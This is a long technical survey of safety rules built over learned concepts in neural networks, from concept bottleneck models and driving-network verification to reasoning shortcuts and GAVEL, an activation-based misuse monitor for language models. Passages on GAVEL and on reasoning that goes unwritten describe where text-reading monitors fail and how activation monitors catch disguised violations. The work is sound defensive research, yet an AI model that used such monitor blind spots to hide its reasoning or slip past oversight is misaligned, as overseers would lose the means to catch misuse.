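An assumption about perception can easily enter the proof, as one of Debot and colleagues' own checks shows. They verified on photographs of celebrities that CMR never predicts "wavy hair" for someone it predicts to be bald. Two of the three rules for wavy hair require "not bald". The third requires all twelve concepts to be true, including both "bald" and "blond hair", and they count it as always false because nobody can be both. That is reasonable for people, but CMR predicts each concept separately, and nothing in its design stops it from predicting both. In their main experiment on these photographs, it got about 87% of the concept values right. The proof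 therefore depends on the network never predicting both.

They also checked that CMR's rules for adding digits never assign two different digits to one image. Both checks are modest, and the researchers left safety-critical tasks to future work.

### Rules between concepts

CMR can prove only half of the constraint about black wings, because "black wings" and "white wings" are both inputs to its rules and the checker must allow for both being true. The 2025 version, Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), adds rules that define concepts in terms of other concepts. A neural network predicts a few *source concepts* directly from the image, and H-CMR works out the rest by selecting and evaluating rules. It learns an order for the concepts, and each rule can use only concepts that come before the one it defines, so no concept can depend on itself.

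If "black wings" is a source concept and every rule for "white wings" requires "not black wings", the checker can prove the other half in the same way. However, consistent predictions can still be wrong. A magpie has both black and white on its wings, so a model that satisfies the constraint must get at least one of the two concepts wrong. The source concepts also still come from an ordinary neural network, so the gap between image and concept remains.

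The rules between concepts make corrections more effective. When a person corrects one concept, H-CMR updates the concepts that depend on it, whereas most bottleneck models leave them unchanged. A mistake in a source concept can spread through the same rules.

### Logic gates before the weighted sum

Most concept bottleneck models have a simpler label predictor, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results. Such a predictor is easy to read but cannot express some simple relationships. For example, an arctic fox has either white or brown fur, depending on its surroundings, but a weighted sum that counts both colours in favour of "arctic fox" gives its highest score to an animal with both.

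*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues) puts a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the weighted sum. Each gate receives two concepts and computes soft versions of all sixteen logical operations on a pair, such as "and", "or" and "implies". For "exactly one of a and b", the soft version is a + b − 2ab, which equals 1 if one concept is 1 and the other 0, and 0 if both are 1 or both are 0. With values of 0.9 and 0.2 it gives 0.74. Because these functions are smooth, ordinary training can adjust how much weight each gate gives to each operation. Choosing the pairs at random worked as well as learning them.

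The gates raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.1% on birds, from 88.8% to 90.0% on animals, and from 55.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 categories. On a dataset of more than 500 kinds of scene, accuracy stayed at about 85%. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network gave lower accuracy than the gates on the first three datasets, so a label predictor that people can read doesn't have to be less accurate. When the gates could use only the eight simplest operations, accuracy on birds fell to 63.3%.

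Corrections also had more effect. When Vemuri and colleagues corrected the most misleading gate for a bird, the model's confidence in the right species rose by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.21 in the standard model, even though they corrected two concepts in the standard model.

The model recovered the correct rules exactly on artificial images made from known logical rules, but the logic it learned from photographs can look arbitrary. For example, one gate for "beach house" learned "has a railing or is used for reading".

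A LogicCBM is less suited to a safety rule than CMR because it still combines its gates in a weighted sum. If the gate for "not black wings" is false, it can lower the score for "pigeon", but other gates can outweigh it. In CMR, a failed condition makes the whole rule false. To guarantee a constraint in a LogicCBM, someone would have to prove that no combination of the other gates can outweigh the gate that encodes it.

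### Separate modules and the safety argument

A manufacturer also has to convince others that its system is safe, and keep its argument valid as the system changes. ISO PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, recommends repeated rounds of collecting data, choosing a design, measuring performance against safety requirements, and finding the causes of failures. Retraining a whole network in each round is expensive and can fix one problem while creating another.

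In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues propose training a separate network for each concept. They test this on German traffic signs, using 43 concepts for colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. A simple method then compares the predicted concepts with the known pattern for each sign and chooses the closest match. Each network can have its own safety requirement, depending on how dangerous its errors are, and engineers can replace one network without changing the others.

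Heidemann and colleagues found one hazard before training any module. A Yield sign and most warning signs are white triangles with a red border, and their concepts differed only in the warning sign's symbol, so a model that missed the symbol would classify the warning sign as Yield. Because the Yield triangle points down and the others point up, the researchers split "triangular" into two concepts, one for each direction. Yield now differs from most warning signs in three concepts. If the model misses the symbol, the result differs from the warning sign in one concept and from Yield in two, so the warning sign is the closer match. When the researchers introduced random errors into up to 5% of the concept values, accuracy on Yield signs fell much less than before the change.

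Testing each module separately also reveals weaknesses that an average would hide. The modules' *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to images with and without the concept, averaged 97.6%, but the worst module, for an arrow pointing to the bottom left, reached 83.3%. If that module raised no false alarms, it missed a third of the arrows. Heidemann and colleagues retrained this module and three other weak ones with signs from Africa, Belgium and Arabic-speaking countries. The module for the "attention" symbol improved from 91.1% to 95.5%. The other three also improved, but by no more than the normal variation between training runs. Accuracy on whole signs rose from 97.66% to 97.83%.

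Modular training makes errors easier to find and repair, but it doesn't make them independent, since mud on a sign can hide its colour, shape and symbol at once. Traffic signs are also an unusually easy case because regulations define exactly which colours and symbols each sign has, and no comparable definition exists for pedestrians.

### The price of labels

The strongest practical objection to these models is that they all need labels for every concept. Labeling 112 attributes in 10,000 photographs takes more than a million judgments. Knab and colleagues call this a practical burden and add that people may not know the full set of relevant concepts in advance.

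Labeling whole categories takes much less work than labeling each image. Someone who knows that a sign is a Stop sign also knows its colour, shape and symbol, and one of the animal datasets that Vemuri and colleagues used has labels for each species instead of each photograph. These labels are wrong whenever a tree hides part of the sign or the animal's tail is out of the picture. They also don't help with a concept like "pedestrian", which varies from one street scene to the next.

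Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, can generate labels too. A language model can propose the concepts, and a model trained on images and text can estimate which ones appear in each picture. In Vemuri and colleagues' comparison, a bottleneck model that obtained its concepts this way correctly identified 74.3% of birds and 89.8% of animals, against 75.2% and 88.8% for a standard model with human labels.

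Those figures measure how well the models identify birds and animals, but a model can identify a bird correctly while getting several concepts wrong. A safety rule requires the concepts themselves to be right. Knab and colleagues warn that generated labels may only replace the assumption that human labels are available with the assumption that a foundation model already understands the concepts.

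Wrong labels also make the test unreliable. Suppose a foundation model labels 1,000 images that contain a pedestrian and misses the pedestrian in 50 of them. A network that learns the same mistakes will get a perfect score against these labels while missing 5% of pedestrians. Detecting these misses requires more reliable labels. Training methods that tolerate noisy labels, which Knab and colleagues also describe, cannot detect them.

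A rule usually has few variables, so engineers can have people label "pedestrian" and "red light" carefully, especially in the test data, and use generated labels for the concepts that affect only how well the car drives. If each concept has its own module, a new dataset needs labels for just one concept. Known rules can also replace some labels. In a test with handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues gave the H-CMR model rules that defined 18 concepts in terms of 10 others, and the model stayed accurate with labels for only some of the concepts.

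These savings are greatest when engineers know before training which rules they will need. If a manufacturer later wants a rule about scooters, it has to collect new labels and train at least one new module, or the whole model if the concepts share a network. Retraining a large language model that is already in use would be far more expensive, so it makes sense to check first whether the model has already learned the concept.

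## The case for rules over concepts found in a network after training

A network that trains for one task often learns other concepts too. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) give the example of a stop-sign detector that may learn to represent octagons and the colour red, although nobody labelled either. If engineers can read such concepts from the finished network, they can write rules over them without retraining it or having to foresee every rule before training. Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that some relevant concepts may be unknown during training, because the specification has gaps or someone later uses the network in a new setting.

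The other advantage is that a rule over internal activations has access to what a model represents as well as what it writes, so it could still apply when the text reveals nothing. A filter that reads the model's messages can detect only what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why this limitation is becoming more of a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

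### Probes and concept directions

Engineers usually read such concepts with a probe, which they train on a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes from an input) without changing the network. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

A *concept direction* is an even simpler way to get the weights. Engineers collect the activations h for examples with the concept and for examples without it, and subtract the averages:

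v = average of h with the concept − average of h without it

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose average activations are (3, 1) on images with a pedestrian and (1, 2) on images without one. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A new image with activations (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with activations (1, 3) scores −1. The point halfway between the two averages scores 2.5, which is a natural threshold, so the first image counts as "pedestrian" and the second doesn't.

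Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but the calculation is the same. It takes almost no compute at run time, and its simple form helps a program prove things about it. However, one direction may not capture every form a concept takes.

### Characterisers in a driving network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues made an early proposal to build safety rules this way in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020). They studied a network that Audi had developed as a standby system. It takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should steer toward, without first listing the objects and lanes in view. One of their rules was that the network must never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

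A bend in the road is as hard to describe in pixels as a stop sign, so they trained a small extra network, the *characteriser*, to recognise it. The characteriser reads the activations z of a late layer, and the driving network's remaining layers start from the same activations. A program can therefore ignore all the earlier layers and check the rule

if h(z) = "bends right", then f(z) ≠ "far left"

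for every z in some set S, where h is the characteriser and f stands for the remaining layers. This makes the proof feasible for a network that may have millions of neurons.

If S contains every possible list of numbers, the program will find counterexamples that no real image could produce. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training images. If a neuron ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, for example, the proof covers only that range. These limits were often still too loose, so in some cases the researchers also recorded how far neighbouring neurons differed. Because the proof doesn't apply outside the recorded limits, a monitor has to check each new image on the road and give a warning if it falls outside them.

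The researchers used this method to prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the characteriser detects a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead, and they suspect that the network itself is the main reason. The training data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway in various weather conditions, so images from other roads may fall outside the limits.

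The first proof does not cover images in which the characteriser fails to detect the bend, a gap it shares with proofs that rely on Xie and colleagues' specification networks. The gap may be worse with a characteriser, because it depends on the tested network's own activations and so lacks the independence that Xie and colleagues recommend. If the early layers process an image incorrectly, both the steering and the characteriser's output can be wrong.

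The monitor also has to work well. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) had tested a simpler one that records which late-layer neurons are on or off for correctly classified training images. It gives a warning when a new image's pattern differs from every recorded pattern by more than a set number of neurons. On German traffic signs, where the network misclassified 3.27% of images overall, a monitor for stop signs that tolerated three differences gave a warning on 4.58%. Of the images that triggered a warning, 54.54% were misclassified. A warning is therefore a useful sign of trouble, but a car that braked at every warning would often brake unnecessarily.

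Some concepts were missing. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to train a characteriser for traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They attribute this to a network's late layers discarding information that its output doesn't need. Earlier layers may still contain the concept, but a proof that starts there has to cover more of the network.

This seriously limits rules over concepts found after training. A rule adds the most protection when a network's output depends too little on some hazard, which is also when the late layers are least likely to contain the concept of that hazard. A separate detector avoids this problem because it can learn to recognize adjacent traffic from the image whether or not the driving network uses that information.

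### Con_spec and the comparison of concepts

Characterisers and probes need labeled examples of each concept. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) get the directions from text instead. They use CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned pictures, which turns both images and text into lists of 512 numbers. A picture and a matching caption get lists that point in similar directions. The direction for "metallic" is the average of CLIP's lists for dozens of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine similarity, from −1 to 1, between the image's list and this average.

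They wanted to check a different model, an image classifier called ResNet18, whose activations CLIP's directions don't fit. They therefore fitted a map from one model's space to the other's:

r(z) = Mz + d

Here z is ResNet18's list of activations for an image. Training adjusts the matrix M and the vector d to bring r(z) as close as possible to CLIP's list for the same image. The strength of "metallic" in ResNet18 is the similarity between r(z) and CLIP's direction for "metallic".

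Their specification language, Con_spec, has a predicate that compares two concepts. The formula

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

means that whenever the model classifies an image as a truck, "wheels" is stronger in it than "ears". Comparing two concepts avoids the question of how strong "wheels" must be to count as present. It also simplifies the proof, because the length of r(z) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. What remains is a set of linear inequalities, which a standard solver handled in seconds. Con_spec can also express that an image contains a concept, defined as that concept being stronger than every concept on a list of irrelevant ones.

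Mangal and colleagues tested this on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 images in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. For trucks, six attributes were relevant, such as wheels and "metallic", and twelve were not. Comparing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 72 comparisons. They first measured how often each comparison held on test images. The rates were mostly high for trucks and cars, but comparisons involving "text" often failed for trucks.

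The map between the two models was imperfect. ResNet18 classified one photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. When Mangal and colleagues passed ResNet18's activations through the map, CLIP's classifier also classified the photograph as a ship. This is desirable in a method for finding out what ResNet18 represents, but a problem for anyone who needs a variable that is true when there is a plane.

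For the proofs, the researchers kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images and searched for exceptions within regions of ResNet18's activation space. The largest region for each class covered the full range of activations for images that ResNet18 assigned to that class. Limiting it to correctly classified images reduced the size of the violations, and splitting it into 10 or 11 boxes reduced it further. Only three small boxes had no violations, and each contained just one valid input, so the proof showed no more than a test on a single image.

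They also checked CLIP itself in regions around the average image of each class and found a counterexample in every case. The violations became much larger as the regions grew.

These failures are hard to interpret because a counterexample is a list of 512 numbers, not a photograph. It may reveal a real fault in the model, or it may be a combination of activations that no image would produce, which Mangal and colleagues found was often the case. They call describing realistic inputs an open problem and suggest that Con_spec may be particularly useful for checking rules at run time, where every input is real.

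### Searching for images that break a rule

Dankworth and Schwalbe propose a search that does end with an image. It builds on *adversarial attacks*, in which a program makes tiny changes to an image until the network gives a wrong answer. Their version looks for the smallest change that breaks a rule over concepts, such as

red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign

They attach a linear probe for each concept to a hidden layer and compute how true the rule is from the probes' scores and the network's output. One smooth version of "a implies b" is 1 − a(1 − b). Take the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign". If "red" scores 0.9, "octagonal" 0.8 and "stop sign" 0.95, then a is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the rule scores 1 − 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.964. An attack that lowers "stop sign" to 0.1 without changing the probes' scores lowers the rule's score to 1 − 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.352. Because the formula is smooth, standard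 attack programs can search for such attacks efficiently.

An ordinary attack might change the picture so that the network no longer detects red and therefore no longer detects a stop sign. This answer is wrong but consistent with the rule "red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign". To break that rule, the concept-based attack has to find an image in which the probes still detect a red octagon but the network doesn't report a stop sign. With the rule "not octagonal ⇒ not a stop sign", it can also find images that the network classifies correctly even though the octagon probe no longer responds. An ordinary attack would miss these cases because the final answer hasn't changed.

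The proposal is a short position paper. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that no more outputs count as successes under their attacks than under ordinary ones, but they only hypothesize that the resulting images will be especially useful for retraining. A rule may also be broken either because the network missed the sign or because the probe misread the concept.

### How GAVEL turns activations into variables

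GAVEL (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete system of this kind for language models. Rozenfeld and colleagues designed it to avoid a common problem with detectors trained on broad collections of harmful text. A detector trained on hate speech, for example, may flag a harmless conversation about an ethnic group's culture because it has learned to respond to the topic. GAVEL detects smaller components separately and combines them with rules. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations share rules for detecting attacks.

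The components are 23 *cognitive elements*, which are concepts in the sense used here. Seven are instructions to the user, such as "click or enter" and "send or transfer". Three are tasks, such as "create content", and six are behaviours, such as "threaten" and "masquerade as human". The remaining seven are topics, such as taxation and personal information.

GAVEL gets from these elements to a decision in four steps:

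1. For each element, GPT-4.1 writes a few hundred short texts, the *excitation data*. For "threaten", one might be a warning that the reader will regret not paying. The language model that GAVEL is to monitor receives each text with an instruction to think about the element while revising it, and a program records its activations as it writes.
2. A small recurrent network, the detector, learns from these recordings to recognise each element. Afterwards it takes the activations for each *token*, a word or part of a word, and outputs 23 separate probabilities, so several elements can be present at once.
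3. A program combines the results into a *presence vector* with one entry per element. The entry is 1 if the detector has found the element anywhere in a window of recent tokens, which in the experiments was usually the whole conversation.
4. The program evaluates each rule on the presence vector. If a rule is true, GAVEL can stop the model, replace its answer or change its activations.

Detectors that used the outputs of the model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, found 95.5% of violations on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors that used another part of each layer. Activations from the middle and later layers worked best.

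Adding a rule over existing elements requires no training. A new element requires new excitation data and a retrained detector, but the language model stays the same. Running the detector added less than 1% to the model's generation time per token.

### The phishing rule

Phishing messages trick people into giving away information or clicking harmful links. GAVEL's rule against writing them is

create content ∧ (click or enter ∨ provide or give ∨ personal information)

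The table applies it to four invented conversations, using the values that an accurate detector should give according to the definitions of the elements.

| What the model writes | Create content | Click or enter | Provide or give | Personal information | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake bank email asking customers to follow a link and enter their password | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | True |
| An article about the history of email | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
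| Advice on which button restarts a router | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | False |
| An invitation with a link to register for a concert | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | True |

The rule correctly flags the first conversation and ignores the next two. It also flags the concert invitation, even though the detector's output is correct, because none of the elements distinguishes a deceptive request from an honest one. Because the window is long, the rule also wrongly becomes true if a user asks for the article on email and later, in the same conversation, for help with the router, since "create content" and "click or enter" are then both 1.

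Even the translation from words to formula needs checking. Rozenfeld and colleagues also give this rule in a readable form for people who write and audit rules. That form lists the instruction to "grant" something, but the formula uses "provide or give", which is a different element.

### How well GAVEL works

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine rules covering phishing, attacks on databases, three kinds of scam, racist and anti-LGBTQ content, conversations that reinforce delusions, and election propaganda. For each rule, they had 150 conversations that broke it and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. They used 50 of the 150 to set thresholds.

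The main comparison is with an *activation classifier*, which also reads the model's activations but learns each kind of misuse as a whole. AUC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations a system flags. All figures are for Mistral-7B.

| Measure | GAVEL | Activation classifier |
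|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| False-positive rate, related harmless conversations | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| False-positive rate, UltraChat | 0.088 | 0.03 |

The first three rows support the case for small components. The classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, and GAVEL flagged almost none. The last row is evidence against it. On UltraChat, a general dataset that Rozenfeld and colleagues did not construct for this test, GAVEL flagged about 9% of conversations, nearly three times as many as the classifier. On DialogSum, another general dataset, GAVEL flagged only 0.8%.

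Some of the UltraChat alarms may come from the rules rather than the detector. The election rule, for instance, applies whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, so it should flag an ordinary news summary. Either way, a company that enforced these rules would interrupt many harmless conversations.

The false-positive rates on related conversations also vary between experiments. In a separate experiment on the choice of activations, the same method flagged 14% of the harmless e-commerce conversations and 9% of the harmless conversations related to racism, compared with 0% for both in the main results.

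GPT-4.1 generated both the excitation data and the test conversations, so the detector may partly depend on that model's style. Tests on outside data are therefore more informative. Rozenfeld and colleagues used an automatic tool to write new elements and rules for three existing datasets, and GAVEL then detected 76% of the phishing examples, 97% of the politically risky ones, and 91% and 98% of two kinds of hate speech. These figures do not measure false alarms.

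None of the nine rules uses negation, although GAVEL allows it. Without negation, wrongly detecting an element can only cause false alarms, and missing one can only cause missed violations. An exception reverses this. If the phishing rule ended with "and not teaching people about phishing", a detector that wrongly found "teaching" would keep the rule from triggering, even on real phishing. Permissions such as the green light also need negation, because a violation is "go and not green". GAVEL's results give no evidence about how well learned concepts work in rules with negation.

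### Does reading the activations help?

Reading a model's activations may reveal more than the text does, but the method should be compared with a second language model that reads the conversation. When Rozenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the definitions behind their rules, it detected open violations about as well as GAVEL did. For these violations, reading activations has no clear advantage in accuracy, though it takes less compute than running a second large model.

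GAVEL's advantage over GPT-4 appeared when the text was less revealing. In one test, a model mixed self-promotion into its medical advice. GPT-4 detected 24% of these conversations and GAVEL detected 73%. But GAVEL detected them by finding "build trust" together with the topic of healthcare, and an honest, reassuring answer could also contain both. GAVEL also detected more violations than GPT-4 in most tests where someone had deliberately disguised them.

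Results in other languages provide better evidence that the elements go beyond particular words. The excitation data were in English, but in tests of four rules GAVEL detected 95% to 97% of violations in Spanish and 86% to 98% in Mandarin, with at most 2% false positives.

### Sparse autoencoders and single neurons

GAVEL still needs examples of every element. Separate units that people could identify and name, already present in the network, would be more convenient. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but for years many researchers thought their responses were too mixed. Anthropic (2023) described the usual objection, which is that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

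A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. A feature such as "threat" could then serve as a variable without any labels. Rozenfeld and colleagues decided against this because sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and the dictionary might not contain the concept a rule needs. Common quality scores also can't always distinguish features that reflect what the network has learned from artefacts of the method.

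In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour is mostly unnecessary. The well-known muddled neurons came from InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary design problems. When the model used later architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay's claim a working hypothesis.

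Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide technical evidence for this approach in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In one model, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons for each token and set the rest to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, which leaves an auditor with far more neurons to name. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether the findings hold for leading companies' models, whose architectures are not public.

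Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion to Cammarata's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by looking at what neurons do instead of what activates them. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running calculation. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that individual facts usually depend on many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

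In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) address whether such neurons make good variables. They selected neurons using descriptions and examples of what the neurons do, then used them to detect harmful text without further training. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They could therefore give engineers a quick first version of a variable, but for a rule that someone has to enforce, the evidence favours collecting labels and training a probe.

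Shone and Dunlap give an example of a neuron that has a consistent effect but still makes a poor variable. The neuron, in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Engineers who noticed only the first use might name it "password cracking", and their rule would then block questions about the Bible.

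## Does a learned concept mean what its name says?

Engineers who name a neuron after inspecting it can choose the wrong name. Choosing the names before training doesn't guarantee the right meanings either, because the network can learn a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still gives correct outputs under the rules used in training. Neuro-symbolic predictors are especially prone to these shortcuts when they learn without concept labels.

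### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

Suppose two networks learn from dashcam images labeled only "stop" or "go", with the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and must go otherwise. One network learns both concepts as intended. The other swaps them, so its variable "pedestrian" is true when the light is red and its variable "red light" is true when there is a pedestrian.

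| In the scene | Correct network: pedestrian, red light | Swapped network: pedestrian, red light | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | False, false | False, false | Go |
| Red light only | False, true | True, false | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | True, false | False, true | Stop |
| Both | True, true | True, true | Stop |

The outputs agree in every row, so no number of additional images labeled "stop" or "go" can distinguish the two networks. Marconato and colleagues point out that the swap is harmless if people need only correct outputs under this one rule. A shield that enforced the same rule with the swapped variables would work just as well.

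The danger comes when someone reuses the concepts in another rule. In one example, a manufacturer builds an autonomous ambulance and adds an exception: in an emergency, go if there is no pedestrian.

| In the scene, during an emergency | Correct network | Swapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Go |
| Both | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance with swapped concepts waits at red lights when the road is clear, and it drives at a pedestrian in the road when there is no red light. Its logic engine applies the exception correctly in every case. Explanations of the network's decisions based on these concepts would also be misleading, since they would attribute a stop for a pedestrian to a red light.

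### Counting the possible meanings

The theory of reasoning shortcuts describes a network's concepts by comparing them with the true ones. Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let α(g) be the combination the network reports. Let β be the rule that turns a combination into an output. The network gives correct outputs on all its training data if

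β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that occurs in the data. The correct reading, α(g) = g, always satisfies this. Any other α that satisfies it is a shortcut, and more data of the same kind cannot rule it out.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a way to count the solutions when the data covers every combination. If n combinations lead to the same output, the network can report any of those n for each of them, which gives nⁿ possibilities. The total is the product of these counts over all outputs. Under the traffic rule, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut is the swap. In another, the network reports "red light, no pedestrian" for every scene in which the car should stop, so its variable "pedestrian" is never true.

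The number of solutions grows quickly as concepts are added. Suppose the network also has a concept for a green light, and the car may go only when the light is green and no red light or pedestrian is present. Seven of the eight combinations then lead to "stop". If all eight appear in the data, there are 7⁷ = 823,543 solutions.

A network can also mix solutions, for example by giving probability 0.5 to each of two readings. A later theorem covers these mixtures for systems that reason with probabilities. It shows that if the correct reading is the only exact solution, any such system with perfect outputs must have learned the correct concepts. The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the output. The count shows which wrong meanings are possible but does not measure how often training produces them.

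### Four causes

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) identifies four factors that determine the count: the rules, the coverage of the data, the training loss, and the class of models that training can produce.

Rules cause shortcuts when they give the same output for different combinations of concept values. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the rule "a or b" gives the same output for three of the four combinations. The rule 2a + b gives a different output for each, so it allows no shortcuts.

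Digit addition, a standard test in this field, shows the effect of data coverage. The network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. If the data contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

With the original two examples, a loss that penalises only wrong sums also gives no penalty to a network that reads both the 2 and the 5 as a 4. A loss that also requires the network to redraw each image from its concepts would penalise that network, because it cannot draw two different digits from the same value.

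The class of models matters because a network that reads both digits together can report them in the wrong order without changing the sum, while a network that reads each digit separately cannot. Similarly, if one part of the driving network received only the traffic lights and another received only the road, only one of the 27 solutions would remain. But someone has to separate those parts of the image first, and Marconato and colleagues warn that using object detectors to do this introduces new errors.

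### Checking whether only one meaning fits

An engineer would like to know before training whether the rules and data allow a shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a constraint-satisfaction problem. A program searches for meanings of the network's outputs that meet a list of conditions. If the only solution it finds is the intended one, there is no shortcut.

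One example has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, each meant to stand for a digit from 0 to 3. The conditions are n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. If each digit must be used once, eight assignments fit, including (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3). Revealing that n₀ is 0 leaves two of the eight, and revealing n₁ as well leaves only one.

Many shortcuts come from symmetries, which are ways of exchanging meanings without breaking any condition. In this example, exchanging 1 and 2 is a symmetry. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a problem has no shortcut, no exchange of two values can turn one valid assignment into another. The converse is false. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Then (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit. Exchanging any two values breaks a condition, so an engineer who checked only for swapped pairs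 would miss the shortcut that rotates all three.

Checking that a solution is unique is coNP-complete, so it is hard in the worst case. A second solution is quick to verify once found, but no known method is guaranteed to show in polynomial time that none exists. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest set of added conditions that removes them are also hard.

Searches on eight benchmark tasks took about half a second or less, although the program stopped any search that found 10,000 solutions. The search on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts, reached that limit. A repair program then added conditions one at a time, each fixing the meaning of one output, and needed 21, one for every concept. Takemura and colleagues used only a few synthetic examples for the driving task, so the full dataset may allow fewer shortcuts.

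### Rules whose condition is never true

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning the intended concept. For example, it can satisfy "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, distinguish this from assigning the wrong meanings to concepts.

In one example, the network has no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule on every image by learning never to report a 9 for an upside-down image, without learning what a 6 looks like.

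In the traffic task, the output labels usually expose this failure. If both variables were always false, the two-way rule would give "go" for scenes labeled "stop", and training would correct the network. The risk is greater when a one-way rule provides most of the supervision, for example when engineers penalize violations of "if pedestrian, stop" on unlabeled images. The network can avoid that penalty either by stopping for pedestrians or by never detecting them.

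For the same reason, a low violation count is weak evidence that a rule works unless engineers also measure how often the concept "pedestrian" is true in scenes that contain a pedestrian.

Takemura and Inoue propose linking each of the network's outputs to one statement in the logic program, so that a violated rule produces a correction for the output responsible. They report that this reduced both kinds of failure on handwritten digits, compared with methods that let partly true statements satisfy a rule.

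### What happens in experiments

In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues showed that training does produce these shortcuts. They compared three systems. DeepProbLog uses probabilistic logic to compute the output from the concepts. Semantic Loss predicts the output with a separate neural layer and adds a penalty for breaking the rule. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

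The researchers first used data that covered every combination and kept only models with nearly perfect outputs. In a task where the output depends on whether an odd number of three bits are 1, every model had learned a shortcut. In digit addition, 97% of DeepProbLog models, 83% of Semantic Loss models and 100% of Logic Tensor Networks had learned one. When they forced the models to process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

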